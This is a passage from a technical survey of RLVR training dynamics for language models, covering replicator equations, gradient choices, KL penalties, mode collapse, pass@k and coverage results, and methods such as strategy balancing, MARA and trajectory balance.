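With ten answers, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.278, and when c is between them the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. At c = 0.2, the equation for M has two solutions, 23.5% and 76.5%. If the other answers start out equal, a leader that begins above 23.5% climbs to 76.5%, and one that begins below 23.5% falls back to 10%. Preventing a collapse early on therefore takes less smoothing than undoing one later.

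Hwang and Hwang prove that these thresholds are the same for the natural and the ordinary gradient, although the choice of gradient matters a lot when scores are fixed. The thresholds do depend on the reward. For TTRL's majority reward, with ten answers and groups of 16, they are 0.363 and 0.766, at least when one answer leads and the others are equally likely.

An experiment tested the thresholds for the agreement reward on a small language model that answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter. With groups of 16, the two predicted thresholds are slightly lower, at 0.0875 and 0.243. As the smoothing was slowly increased, a collapsed model stopped favouring particular letters at 0.243 in three runs and at 0.240 in the fourth. As the smoothing was decreased, a spread-out model collapsed between 0.103 and 0.119, somewhat earlier than predicted. This agreement is impressive for a theory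 of a single question, but the questions shared trainable parameters and mostly moved together, so each run counts as roughly one observation, not 64.

### The test on MATH-500

Uniform smoothing makes little sense when the number of possible answers is unlimited, so for free-form mathematics Hwang and Hwang used a bonus for rare answers. Each sampled answer earns an extra c_b × log(G/N), where N is the number of times it appears in its group of G. Near collapse, a typical group of eight that still gives a signal has seven copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leading answer earns 1 + c_b log(8/7) and the rare answer earns c_b log 8. The rare answer therefore earns more if c_b log 7 exceeds 1, which requires c_b above 0.514.

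This holds when the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it is added afterwards, the division has already enlarged the majority reward, so the bonus needs to be about 2.7 times as strong to keep a spread-out model from collapsing.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, picked so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on about half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems had collapsed onto one answer, depending on the run. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division kept that share at 2% or less in all six runs. When the same bonus was added after the division, 62% to 77% of the problems still collapsed.

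The table gives the average accuracy of single answers (pass@1), the average share of problems with at least one right answer among 32 (pass@32), and the average accuracy of the most common of the 32 answers.

| | pass@1 | pass@32 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | 81.6% | 53.7% |
| Trained without a bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| Trained with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 51.8% |

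Training with the bonus produced a higher pass@32 and a lower pass@1 than training without it. The resulting model still scored ten points lower than the untrained model on pass@32, and only one point higher on pass@1.

The middle row is close to what the equation predicts. If every question settles on its initial leader, single answers should become as accurate as the majority vote was at the start, 53.7%, and the vote's accuracy should not change. Pass@1 rose most of the way to 53.7%, and the vote became slightly less accurate. But the prediction fails for many individual questions, since the most common answer changed on about 35% of them. Some of these changes reflect sampling error in identifying the initial leader, but Hwang and Hwang did not measure how many.

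When a question's most probable answer is wrong, the bonus can't make the right answer the most probable one. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single question, exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. The bonus can still keep the right answer available for a later verifier to select.

The weakness becomes more visible over longer training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes how training on such self-generated rewards succeeds early and then collapses. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study they review, adding a little outside information, in the form of a formal proof check on the majority answer, brought the average score over nine benchmarks to 35.4%, close to the 35.6% from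 training with the true answers.

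## Language models: shared parameters and what counts as an alternative

In most of the examples so far, each alternative has its own logit. A language model has far too many possible outputs for that. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), there are 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and one set of weights determines all their probabilities. Training that changes the probability of one answer therefore also changes the probabilities of others, including answers to questions that weren't used in training.

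### How reinforcing one output changes another

Let θ stand for the model's weights and U_i for the gradient of log q_i with respect to θ, which is the direction in weight space that raises log q_i fastest. If training samples output j with advantage A_j, a policy-gradient step changes the weights by η A_j U_j. To first order, the log-probability of output i then changes by

η A_j U_i·U_j

where U_i·U_j is the sum of the products of matching entries. If this coupling is positive, reinforcing j also makes i more likely. If it is negative, i becomes less likely. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, build a theory of RLVR on this expression.

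Averaging over the outputs that the model might sample gives

d log q_i/dt = sum over j of q_j A_j (U_i·U_j)

The replicator equation has A_i on the right-hand side. The two agree for every choice of scores, up to a change of speed, only if

U_i·U_j = δ_ij/q_i − 1

Substituting this, the first term gives A_i, and the second gives minus the mean advantage, which is zero. No other coupling works. Because the advantages average to zero, the match determines the coupling only up to an added constant for each i. The coupling is symmetric, so this constant must be the same for every i. The q_i-weighted sum of the U_i is also zero, so the constant is −1.

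So in the replicator model, reinforcing one output lowers the log-probability of every other output by the same amount, however similar they are. The table compares this with the ordinary gradient when each alternative has its own logit, where the coupling between alternatives i and j is δ_ij − q_i − q_j + sum of q_k². It uses the probabilities from the arithmetic example, with 20% on step-by-step work, 50% on the formula and 30% on the rough estimate.

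| Pair | Replicator | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step with itself | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| Formula with itself | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Estimate with itself | 2.33 | 0.78 |
| Step by step with formula | −1 | −0.32 |
| Step by step with estimate | −1 | −0.12 |
| Formula with estimate | −1 | −0.42 |

A language model adds couplings of another kind. It writes one token after another, so log q_i is a sum over tokens, and two answers with the same opening share part of that sum. Suppose a model opens with algebra half the time and with a diagram half the time. After algebra it finishes correctly nine times in ten and slips once in ten, and on this problem the diagram always fails. Give the choice of opening and the choice between finishing correctly and slipping separate logits, and apply the ordinary gradient:

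| Output | Probability | Score | Coupling with correct algebra | Relative growth, ordinary gradient | Relative growth, replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct algebra | 45% | 1 | +0.52 | +0.234 | +0.55 |
| Algebra with a slip | 5% | 0 | +0.32 | +0.144 | −0.45 |
| Diagram | 50% | 0 | −0.50 | −0.225 | −0.45 |

The slip is always wrong, but it becomes more likely at first because it shares an opening with answers that usually succeed. The diagram has the same score and becomes less likely. But under the replicator equation, the probabilities of two outputs with the same score always change at the same relative rate.

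One can still force such motion into replicator form by treating the whole right-hand side of the averaged equation as output i's score. Huang and colleagues do this, defining an answer's "fitness" as the sum of its couplings with answers to every question in the training set. They point out that a correct but specialised method can then have negative fitness, because training on the rest of the data lowers its probability. The equation keeps its form, but the score no longer measures whether the answer is right.

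### When the weights cannot follow the flow

The natural gradient would remove the problem in the algebra example, since the two choices together can still produce any distribution over the three outputs. It helps less when the model can't produce every distribution. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) gives a counterexample in which each output's contribution to the update is divided by its length, a common adjustment. An output's effective score is then its reward minus the mean reward, divided by its length.

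The example has three outcomes and a mean reward of 0.9:

| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Length | Effective score | Natural gradient, all distributions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10% | 0 | 100 | −0.009 | −0.0019 |
| Short success | 10% | 1 | 1 | +0.100 | +0.0090 |
| Long success | 80% | 1 | 100 | +0.001 | −0.0071 |

The last column is the replicator equation applied to the effective scores. The short success takes probability from both other outcomes, including the failure, so the model succeeds more often. Schwab proves more generally that if rewards are 0 or 1 and training can move every outcome's probability freely, length normalisation never reverses the natural gradient's improvement.

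Now the model has only one adjustable number, θ, and each probability is proportional to its starting value times exp(θ h_i), where h is −9 for the failure, 1 for the short success and 8 for the long one. Raising θ shifts probability towards the long success and increases the return (the expected reward) by 1.46 per unit of θ. But the length-normalised update mainly favours the short success, whose share rises only if θ falls. Lowering θ also raises the failure's share, three times as fast as the short success's in relative terms. The exact natural-gradient step still lowers θ, at a rate of about 0.0011, and the return falls at about 0.0016.

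The replicator velocity points in a direction the restricted model can't move. The natural gradient follows the closest permitted direction, as measured by Fisher–Rao length, and here that direction leads downhill.

Restriction alone does not cause this reversal, because with the true rewards the natural gradient never lowers the return to first order in any family. Schwab also shows that the reversal can't happen if all successes have one length and all failures another. Lengths must vary within at least one of these groups, and the hundredfold difference here is extreme. The result also applies only to the current step. In Schwab's simulation of a branching process, length-normalised training first lost return, then recovered and overtook training without normalisation.

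### Grouping outputs into strategies

If single answers are the wrong unit, one can look for groups of answers that training moves together. Huang and colleagues call such groups strategies and define them from the couplings. An answer's neighbours are the answers that have a positive coupling with it and whose couplings with everything else match its own to within a tolerance ε. Answers with exactly the same neighbours form a strategy. The definition does not refer to the text of the answers or to whether they are right.

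Their main theorem concerns GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO. After an initial period, a single strategy very probably holds nearly all the probability on a given question and keeps it until step 1/η. The proof derives replicator-like equations at two levels, for the answers within a strategy and for the strategies. The next step is an argument that the strategies' shares change much faster than the quantities that determine their fitness, so those quantities can be treated as fixed for a while.

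The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1.
- The training and test questions come from the same source, and there are many of both.
- Answers are long, and 1/η is much larger than their length in tokens but much smaller than the cube of that length. Answers of 1,000 tokens and a learning rate of one in a million qualify.
- No two strategies have exactly the same average advantage.

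The last assumption is the most doubtful. Huang and colleagues derive it as a lemma, arguing that a tie would require a continuously varying quantity to take one exact value. But when rewards are 0 or 1 and clipping has no effect, their formula for GRPO gives every right answer to a question the same expected advantage, so two strategies that never fail tie exactly.

The predicted timing also fits poorly with gradual narrowing. In the proof, the initial period lasts on the order of 1/(η × length²) or log(1/η) steps, whichever is larger. For the values above, that is about 14 steps, but this estimate omits constants that the proof does not specify and that could change it greatly.

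A second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies a model needs for a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues combine the two theorems to explain why accuracy sometimes drops sharply late in training. They argue that training keeps reducing the number of strategies until it falls below the minimum.

They tested a method that penalises any strategy for growing faster than the others. The table gives accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, averaged over four answers per problem. The fourth column shows the best of five standard methods, including GRPO.

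| Model and year | Before training | GRPO | Best standard method | With balanced strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2026 | 13.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 21.6% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2026 | 3.3% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2025 | 5.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter model got four more answers right out of 120 on each test, which could easily be luck. The 16 extra right answers from Qwen3-4B on the 2026 problems are harder to attribute to luck. With 128 attempts per problem, the lead over the other methods grows to about 30 percentage points. A third model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, scored 33.3% on the 2026 problems, compared with 25.0% under the better of two standard methods.

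These results support the practical advice more than the theory, because the groups in the training runs are not the groups in the theorem. Both the training groups and their number were imposed. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote four short descriptions of solution methods for each question in advance, and each description started its own set of answers.

A separate check on correct answers to MATH-500 problems links the two kinds of group. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted the answers by method, and pairs that used the same method had much more positive couplings than pairs that used different ones. With ε = 0.05, the groups computed from gradients corresponded to the methods. This is evidence that solution methods are reflected in the gradients, but it comes from one model before this training, and the number of groups depends on ε. Huang and colleagues consider it impractical to follow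 the gradient-based strategies through a run. They instead track a signal computed from the logits, which takes less compute, so nobody has yet observed a strategy's share rising in proportion to its advantage.

### A model built from two policies

Barzdukas and colleagues build the groups into the model, so they don't have to determine which groups are real. Their experiment with the policies "Alice" and "Bob" is the cleanest test so far of whether training reweights a few fixed alternatives.

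The policy Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and the policy Bob does the opposite. To build the mixture, the researchers used each of 375 multiple-choice science questions twice, once with each label, and wrote a reply by each policy to each labelled question. Every reply began with the policy's name. After fine-tuning on these 1,500 transcripts, Gemma 3 1B Instruct chose each name about half the time. When the researchers supplied the name, the model behaved as that policy should.

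They then ran reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all labelled A, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for the choice of name. Averaged over five random seeds, the probability of answering as Alice rose from about 0.5 to about 1, accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0.

Since only the labels differ, the model still had the knowledge it needed for B but stopped following the policy that used it there. Its final accuracy on A is also close to the original Gemma model's 65.1%.

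Accuracy on A rose only from 0.40 to 0.63, though it should double if Alice becomes twice as likely. Barzdukas and colleagues traced this to how they measured accuracy. They used temperature 0, at which the model always writes its most probable next token, but they read the probability of each name directly from the model. At temperature 0, a slight preference for one name on a question becomes a certainty. In preliminary runs at temperature 1, where the model samples from its actual probabilities, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as expected if Alice's own accuracy stayed at 0.60 and only her share changed.

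Training never used a B question, so the fall on B questions would not have happened if every prompt had its own distribution over answers, as in the earlier sections. The replicator equation can describe the result only if the alternatives are whole policies, each covering both kinds of prompt. In this model, the shared weights couple the choice of name on A to the choice of name on B so strongly that the two act as a single choice.

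The coupling was looser in one variation, where the policies had no names and differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. After training on B, the model always reasoned in Chinese on B questions but sometimes went back to English on A questions, where it occasionally still answered correctly. Accuracy on the untrained side fell to zero in every run of the other variations, which used three further models of up to 27 billion parameters and two different reading and science tests in place of the labels.

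The construction also works with more policies. With six labels, each of 20 policies answered questions under three labels and refused them under the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the one policy that answered under all three had a probability of 1. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others.

The replicator equation and the ordinary gradient lead to this same endpoint, but their time courses could distinguish them. Alice's log-odds rise at a constant rate under the replicator equation, whereas under the ordinary gradient they rise 25 times more slowly at 99% probability than at even odds.

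In the earlier experiment with policies that answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026, the 2025 policy reached 81% in the first round of training. It could not have passed 75% if the 2025 and 2026 policies had kept their ratio of 3 to 1. This favours the ordinary gradient, but the evidence is weak because fine-tuning only approximately reproduced the intended ratio.

### Higher accuracy, narrower coverage

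In ordinary language models nobody knows the alternatives in advance, and most of the evidence comes from counting what the models produce. Researchers compare pass@1 with pass@k, where k is a larger number of answers. When they can list every valid solution to a problem, they also measure coverage, the share of those solutions that appear in a fixed number of samples.

With a perfect checker, exact expectations and a separate distribution for each question, both the replicator equation and the ordinary gradient raise the chance of a right answer on every training question, so pass@k rises for every k. Under the replicator equation, each correct answer also gains probability, since its score of 1 is always above the mean, and coverage rises too. Under the ordinary gradient, the rarer correct answers can lose probability. A drop in coverage therefore counts against the replicator equation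 with whole answers as alternatives, while a drop in pass@k counts against every model that treats questions separately and scores exactly.

Several studies, including *The Invisible Leash* (2025) by Fang Wu and colleagues, report that RLVR leaves models with a narrow set of answers. Such results show that probability concentrates, but a study tests the replicator equation only if it also compares how fast different alternatives gain or lose probability with how well they score.

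Some losses might be measurement artefacts, for example if longer answers hit a length limit. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examines this for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. On 33 of 1,060 new competition problems, the model had succeeded before reinforcement learning but failed all 128 attempts afterwards. Of those 4,224 attempts, 99.1% ended normally with a final answer, so cut-off or missing answers don't explain the failures. Luck may explain some of them, because the model had solved these problems only one to three times before, and a model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 on a problem would fail all 128 new attempts 37% of the time.

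Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, offer an explanation based on sampling and shared weights. They first show that fully optimising the expected advantage with a KL penalty of strength β makes every correct way of answering more likely. This optimum is where the replicator flow arrives at time 1/β when the advantages are used as scores. They then consider a group of G sampled answers in which answer i appears N_i times. Its logit shifts by N_i A_i/(βG), so the logit of an answer that doesn't appear stays the same, and its probability changes only through normalisation.

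Suppose a model answers a question by algebra with probability 60%, by diagram with probability 10% and by guessing with probability 30%, and that algebra and the diagram always give the right answer. With β = 1, an update on a group of six algebra answers and two wrong guesses lowers the correct but unsampled diagram method to 8.2%. At its original 10%, the diagram is missing from 43% of groups of eight. Fan and colleagues prove that all unsampled answers lose probability whenever every sampled right answer is more likely than every sampled wrong one, which is typical once a model does well on a question.

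The paper attributes this effect to finite samples, but its formula implies that the effect also comes partly from the ordinary gradient's bias toward likely answers. As groups grow, N_i/G approaches the answer's own probability, q_i, and the shift becomes q_i A_i/β, which is the ordinary gradient's rule. Even with unlimited samples, the diagram's probability would fall to 9.0%.

Their second mechanism is coupling between related questions. If the gradients for two questions point in similar directions, training on the answers sampled for one also makes those answers more probable for the other, and makes correct answers that weren't sampled less probable. In a small test, Fan and colleagues trained a model only on Persian cats and measured its accuracy on Siamese cats. Accuracy fell faster when the coupling was stronger and when the groups were larger. The effect of group size would be unexpected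 if small samples were the main problem. The test gives evidence of coupling but doesn't measure whether the shares follow the replicator equation.

The most detailed study, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026), uses Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution. The study followed two training runs on held-out puzzles, with 320 samples per puzzle. One run applied PPO to Qwen2.5-3B, and the other was a public GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version of that model.

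| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 7.6% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 44.1% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Coverage under PPO peaked at step 50 and then fell, but it ended slightly above that of the untrained model, which rarely wrote an answer in the required format. Even on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. The model solved no new puzzles between those steps, and 33 that it had stopped solving remained unsolved after 2,048 attempts each.

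Zhou and Li asked where in an answer the alternatives disappear. They grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operation. They then split the chance of solving a puzzle through a given opening into the chance of choosing that opening and the chance of solving the puzzle from there. Almost all the loss was in the chance of choosing the opening. They also scored the same valid solutions under an early and a late PPO checkpoint. Under the late checkpoint, tokens before the first operation were about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens were only about 1.3 times less likely.

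When given an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the model at step 275 completed a valid solution with that opening 21.2% of the time, up from 11.3% at step 50. When not given the opening, the model at step 275 produced such a solution 1.8% of the time. Another test used 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275. The later model no longer started these solutions itself, but when given the opening, it still finished correctly 52.9% of the time, about as often as before.

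The replicator equation's prediction depends on what counts as an alternative. If the alternatives are whole solutions, all valid ones earn the same reward, and the equation predicts that coverage rises, which the data contradict. If they are openings, each with its own success rate, the equation predicts that probability moves from weaker openings to stronger ones. Coverage can then fall, which fits the same data.

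Zhou and Li's formula for the openings is the ordinary softmax gradient, q_b (μ_b − μ̄), where q_b is the probability of opening b, μ_b its success rate and μ̄ the average success rate. They use it to motivate their measurements and do not fit it to them, so the study shows that probability concentrates and where, but tests neither this formula nor the replicator equation. A test would check whether the log-ratio of two openings' probabilities changes with the difference in their success rates, as the replicator equation requires, or with the difference in their values of q_b (μ_b − μ̄). The success rates also change, as the rise from 11.3% to 21.2% shows. Because the puzzles were held out of training, every change on them came through shared weights.

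One of their examples, a school problem about how many cookies a baker made last year, comes closer to a test. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct answers. If the ratio between correct approaches had stayed the same, about 11 of the 64 answers after reinforcement learning would have worked backwards. None did, and 53 set up the same equation. The replicator equation with tied methods cannot explain that, but Zhou and Li chose the problem to illustrate the narrowing, so it may not be typical.

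Other results in the same study weaken the case that RLVR always narrows what a model can do. After reinforcement learning, pass@64 across six mathematics benchmarks held steady for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and rose for the OLMo-3 models. The last column shows how varied the first calculation in an answer is, measured as entropy in nats.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Variety of first calculation |
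|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after RLVR | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| OLMo-3 7B, fine-tuned on examples | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 7B, then trained on preferences | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 7B, then RLVR | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

In the Qwen model, the openings became less varied but the share of problems it could solve did not shrink, which is roughly how the ordinary gradient would behave when several openings work. In OLMo-3, accuracy rose at both budgets and the openings stayed nearly as varied as before, which is closer to the replicator equation with tied methods. Zhou and Li attribute the difference to earlier training stages. The two model families also differ in their data and reinforcement learning, and averages over six benchmarks can't show which equation either model followed.

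## Objectives whose optimum is spread out

The expected score is linear in the probabilities, so no mixture scores higher than the best single alternative. Adding a suitable nonlinear term can move the optimum inside the simplex, where every alternative keeps some probability. The amount each alternative keeps depends on the term, and training may still not reach that optimum.

### A KL penalty

Let p be a fixed reference distribution, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalised objective is

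J(q) − λ KL(q‖p)

Its derivative with respect to q_i is r_i − λ log(q_i/p_i) − λ. The final −λ is the same for every alternative and cancels, so the Fisher–Rao gradient is a replicator equation with the scores

f_i(q) = r_i − λ log(q_i/p_i)

An alternative's score falls as it becomes more common than it was under p, and rises as it becomes rarer. The log-ratio of two alternatives, u = log(q_i/q_j), then follows

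du/dt = (r_i − r_j) + λ log(p_i/p_j) − λu

Without the penalty only r_i − r_j would remain, and u would grow forever. The term −λu stops the growth, and u converges to

u* = log(p_i/p_j) + (r_i − r_j)/λ

The distance from u* shrinks like exp(−λt) from any start inside the simplex. Since this holds for every pair, the flow converges to

q*_i = p_i exp(r_i/λ) / Z, where Z = sum over j of p_j exp(r_j/λ)

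The optimum of the penalised objective is the reward-tilted distribution. If training starts at p, the unpenalised flow passes through this distribution at t = 1/λ, which is why early stopping acts like a penalty.

The ordinary gradient has the same resting point, but it moves rare alternatives towards that point slowly. Suppose algebra and the diagram always succeed, the reference gives algebra twice the probability of the diagram, and the guess has disappeared. If the diagram has dropped to 1%, the ordinary gradient restores it about fifty times more slowly than the replicator flow.

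### How much diversity the penalty preserves

The penalty gives every alternative a minimum share at the optimum. Since Z is at most exp(r_max/λ), the share of alternative i is at least p_i exp(−(r_max − r_i)/λ). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the positive shares that a penalised model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". This is true of the support, the set of alternatives with non-zero probability, but some of those probabilities can be too small to matter.

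The exact method, the shortcut and the guess have scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and reference probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. At λ = 0.1, the optimum gives the exact method 35% and the shortcut 65%. At λ = 0.01, the 0.1 gap between their scores is ten times λ, and the exact method gets 99.98%. At λ = 0.001, the shortcut's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³, so small that it will never be sampled.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same gap of 0.1 and describe 0.001 as a commonly used penalty strength. They argue that even a perfect optimiser would lose diversity in such cases, so the loss is not a failure of optimisation.

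Their formula also gives the strength at which two alternatives become equally likely:

λ = (r_i − r_j) / log(p_j/p_i)

The exact method and the shortcut are equally likely when λ is 0.1/ln 5, or about 0.062. At higher λ the shortcut is more likely because the reference gives it more probability, and at lower λ the exact method is more likely because it scores higher. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with two peaks, scoring 0.75 and 1.0. The formula predicted that the more likely peak would change at λ = 0.132, and they observed the change between 0.15 and 0.10. The exact method and the shortcut can therefore have equal probability, but only near one value of λ, and a third good alternative would generally need a different value.

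### Binary rewards

When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, the unpenalised objective has infinitely many optima. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as the penalty weight λ goes to zero, the reward-tilted distribution approaches one of these optima, the filtered model, which is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. The replicator flow also ends at the filtered model when it starts from the reference.

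Let A be the reference's chance of a correct answer. At penalty strength λ the optimum is correct with probability

A exp(1/λ) / (1 − A + A exp(1/λ))

A reference model that starts at 10% accuracy needs λ of about 0.23 to reach 90%, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. Because the same λ leads to different final accuracies depending on the starting accuracy, Dymetman suggests choosing the target accuracy and calculating λ from it.

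Another consequence, which GX-Chen and colleagues stress, is that the probabilities of two correct answers have the same ratio at the optimum as in the reference, for every λ. Weakening the penalty therefore never makes the rarer one more likely relative to the other.

They count this as collapse because they call a distribution multimodal only if all its high-reward samples have high probability. But every correct answer is more likely at the optimum than in the reference, so a model whose pass@k falls below its starting value can't have reached the exact optimum.

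### The other meaning of mode-seeking

One explanation is that the model cannot represent the optimum, q*. The penalised objective equals λ log Z − λ KL(q‖q*), so maximising it means minimising KL(q‖q*), whatever distributions the model can produce. Researchers call KL(q‖q*) the reverse KL and KL(q*‖q) the forward KL.

Textbooks often call the reverse KL "mode-seeking". *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) describes the standard case, in which a distribution with one peak has to fit a target with several. Minimising the reverse KL tends to put the distribution on one peak, while minimising the forward KL spreads it over all of them and the gaps between them. "Mode-seeking" in this sense doesn't refer to the replicator's movement towards high scores.

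Forward and reverse KL can favor different models when the model cannot represent the target. Suppose an answer has a setup and a finish, each algebraic or graphical, and is correct only if the two match. The target gives each matching pair probability 1/2, which a model that chooses the two parts independently cannot reproduce. The reverse KL is infinite if this model ever mixes the styles, so minimizing it produces a model that always uses the same matching pair. The forward KL is lowest when the model chooses each style with equal probability for each part, which makes half its answers wrong. If the model can instead choose the finish after seeing the setup, both divergences reach zero at the target, so minimizing either one keeps both styles equally likely.

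GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate the same point by comparing a bell curve, which has one peak, with a flexible distribution that has a separate probability for each value. They argue that large models are closer to the flexible distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, takes the common view that mode-seeking is "a structural property of reverse KL". It presents this as an advantage of reinforcement learning, arguing that a model can move one mode towards the reward without changing its other knowledge.

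Dymetman argues that language models are restricted in which distributions they can reach. A model can easily memorise one correct answer, since it only has to make one token likely at each position, but matching the filtered model is hard because it requires coordinating the choices at every branching point. When the penalty is weak, accuracy matters most, and the most accurate distributions the model can reach may be the narrow ones.

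Dymetman's demonstration uses strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first symbol equals the last. The model picks each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so at the third position it has no record of the first. Nine of the 27 strings are correct, and the reference is right about 35% of the time. Exact gradient ascent on the penalised objective gave the following:

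| Penalty strength λ | Where the probability ends up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% on 000, the rest spread over many strings |
| 0.2 | 97% on 000, 111 and 222 |
| 0.1 | 97% on 000 |

The filtered model would put about 49% of its probability on the six correct strings that the trained model stops producing. A forward-KL fit stays much closer to the filtered model, but the family is so restricted that preserving diversity loses nearly all the gain in accuracy, and the fit is right only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference.

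Dymetman presents the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction. Those models can condition on everything they have generated, so they are far less restricted than this one. But collapse can happen even without the restriction. When the third choice could depend on both earlier symbols, the model could represent the filtered distribution exactly, yet it still collapsed under gradient ascent with a weak penalty. Starting from the solution for a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. This is consistent with the ordinary gradient having only a weak effect on rare alternatives.

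### Changing the penalty or the reward

If the reverse KL causes the loss of diversity, one possible remedy is to use a different divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this remedy has been neglected, and Dymetman cites their finding that alternatives to the reverse KL improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

Penalising with the forward KL is not the same as minimising a forward KL to the reward-tilted distribution, though. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the objective J(q) − λ KL(p‖q) has a different optimum. Setting its derivative, r_i + λ p_i/q_i, equal to a common constant Λ gives

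q_i = λ p_i / (Λ − r_i)

where Λ exceeds every score and makes the probabilities sum to 1. As λ shrinks, a losing alternative's share falls roughly in proportion to λ p_i divided by its score gap, where the reverse KL would make it fall exponentially. At λ = 0.01 the example's exact method gets 98.5%, the shortcut 0.5% and the guess 1.0%. The guess keeps more than the much better shortcut because the reference used it so often.

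*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the reverse KL worked better. The paper suggests that the forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold for a good answer and takes as its anchor z the good answer that the reference finds most likely. Every good answer i then gets the reward

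r_z + λ log(p_z/p_i)

Substituting this into the reward-tilted distribution cancels p_i, so all the good answers become equally likely. With λ = 0.1, a bonus of only 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, makes the diagram as likely as algebra. GX-Chen and colleagues report higher quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

### Trajectory balance

Ahmadi and colleagues train a diffusion language model towards the reward-tilted distribution by a different loss. Their method, TraFL, borrows a condition called trajectory balance from generative flow networks, which are models built to sample outcomes in proportion to a reward. For a sampled path i, define the residual

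δ_i = log q_i − log p_i − r_i/λ + log Z

The loss is the average of δ_i² over the model's own samples. It is zero exactly when q_i = p_i exp(r_i/λ)/Z, the same target as under the KL penalty. When λ = 0.2 and the model is still at the reference, the residuals are −2.98 for the exact method, −2.48 for the shortcut and +1.52 for the guess. Gradient descent on the loss therefore makes the exact method and the shortcut more likely and the guess less likely.

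Computing Z would require summing over every possible output, so a small network trained alongside the model predicts log Z from the prompt.

Not only is the target the same, but so is the average update. For samples from the current model, the expected gradient of the loss is

2 × sum over i of q_i δ_i ∇log q_i = 2 ∇KL(q‖q*)

An error in log Z adds the same constant to every δ_i. This constant drops out of the average gradient because the q_i-weighted sum of ∇log q_i is zero. So with exact probabilities, trajectory balance is on average ordinary gradient ascent on the KL-penalised objective, with log Z as a baseline. Any advantage it has over ordinary gradient ascent must come from its behaviour with finite samples or from the approximations.

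The baseline, log Z, could help correct an imbalance between methods. Suppose algebra has grown to 97% when its target is 67%. In a group where every answer uses algebra, GRPO's advantages are all zero. With the correct log Z, algebra's residual is +0.37, so the update lowers algebra's probability and raises the diagram's. But the network learns log Z from the same samples, which are almost all algebra. Its best fit makes the average residual zero, which reduces algebra's residual to 0.08. After a complete collapse to algebra, that residual would be zero.

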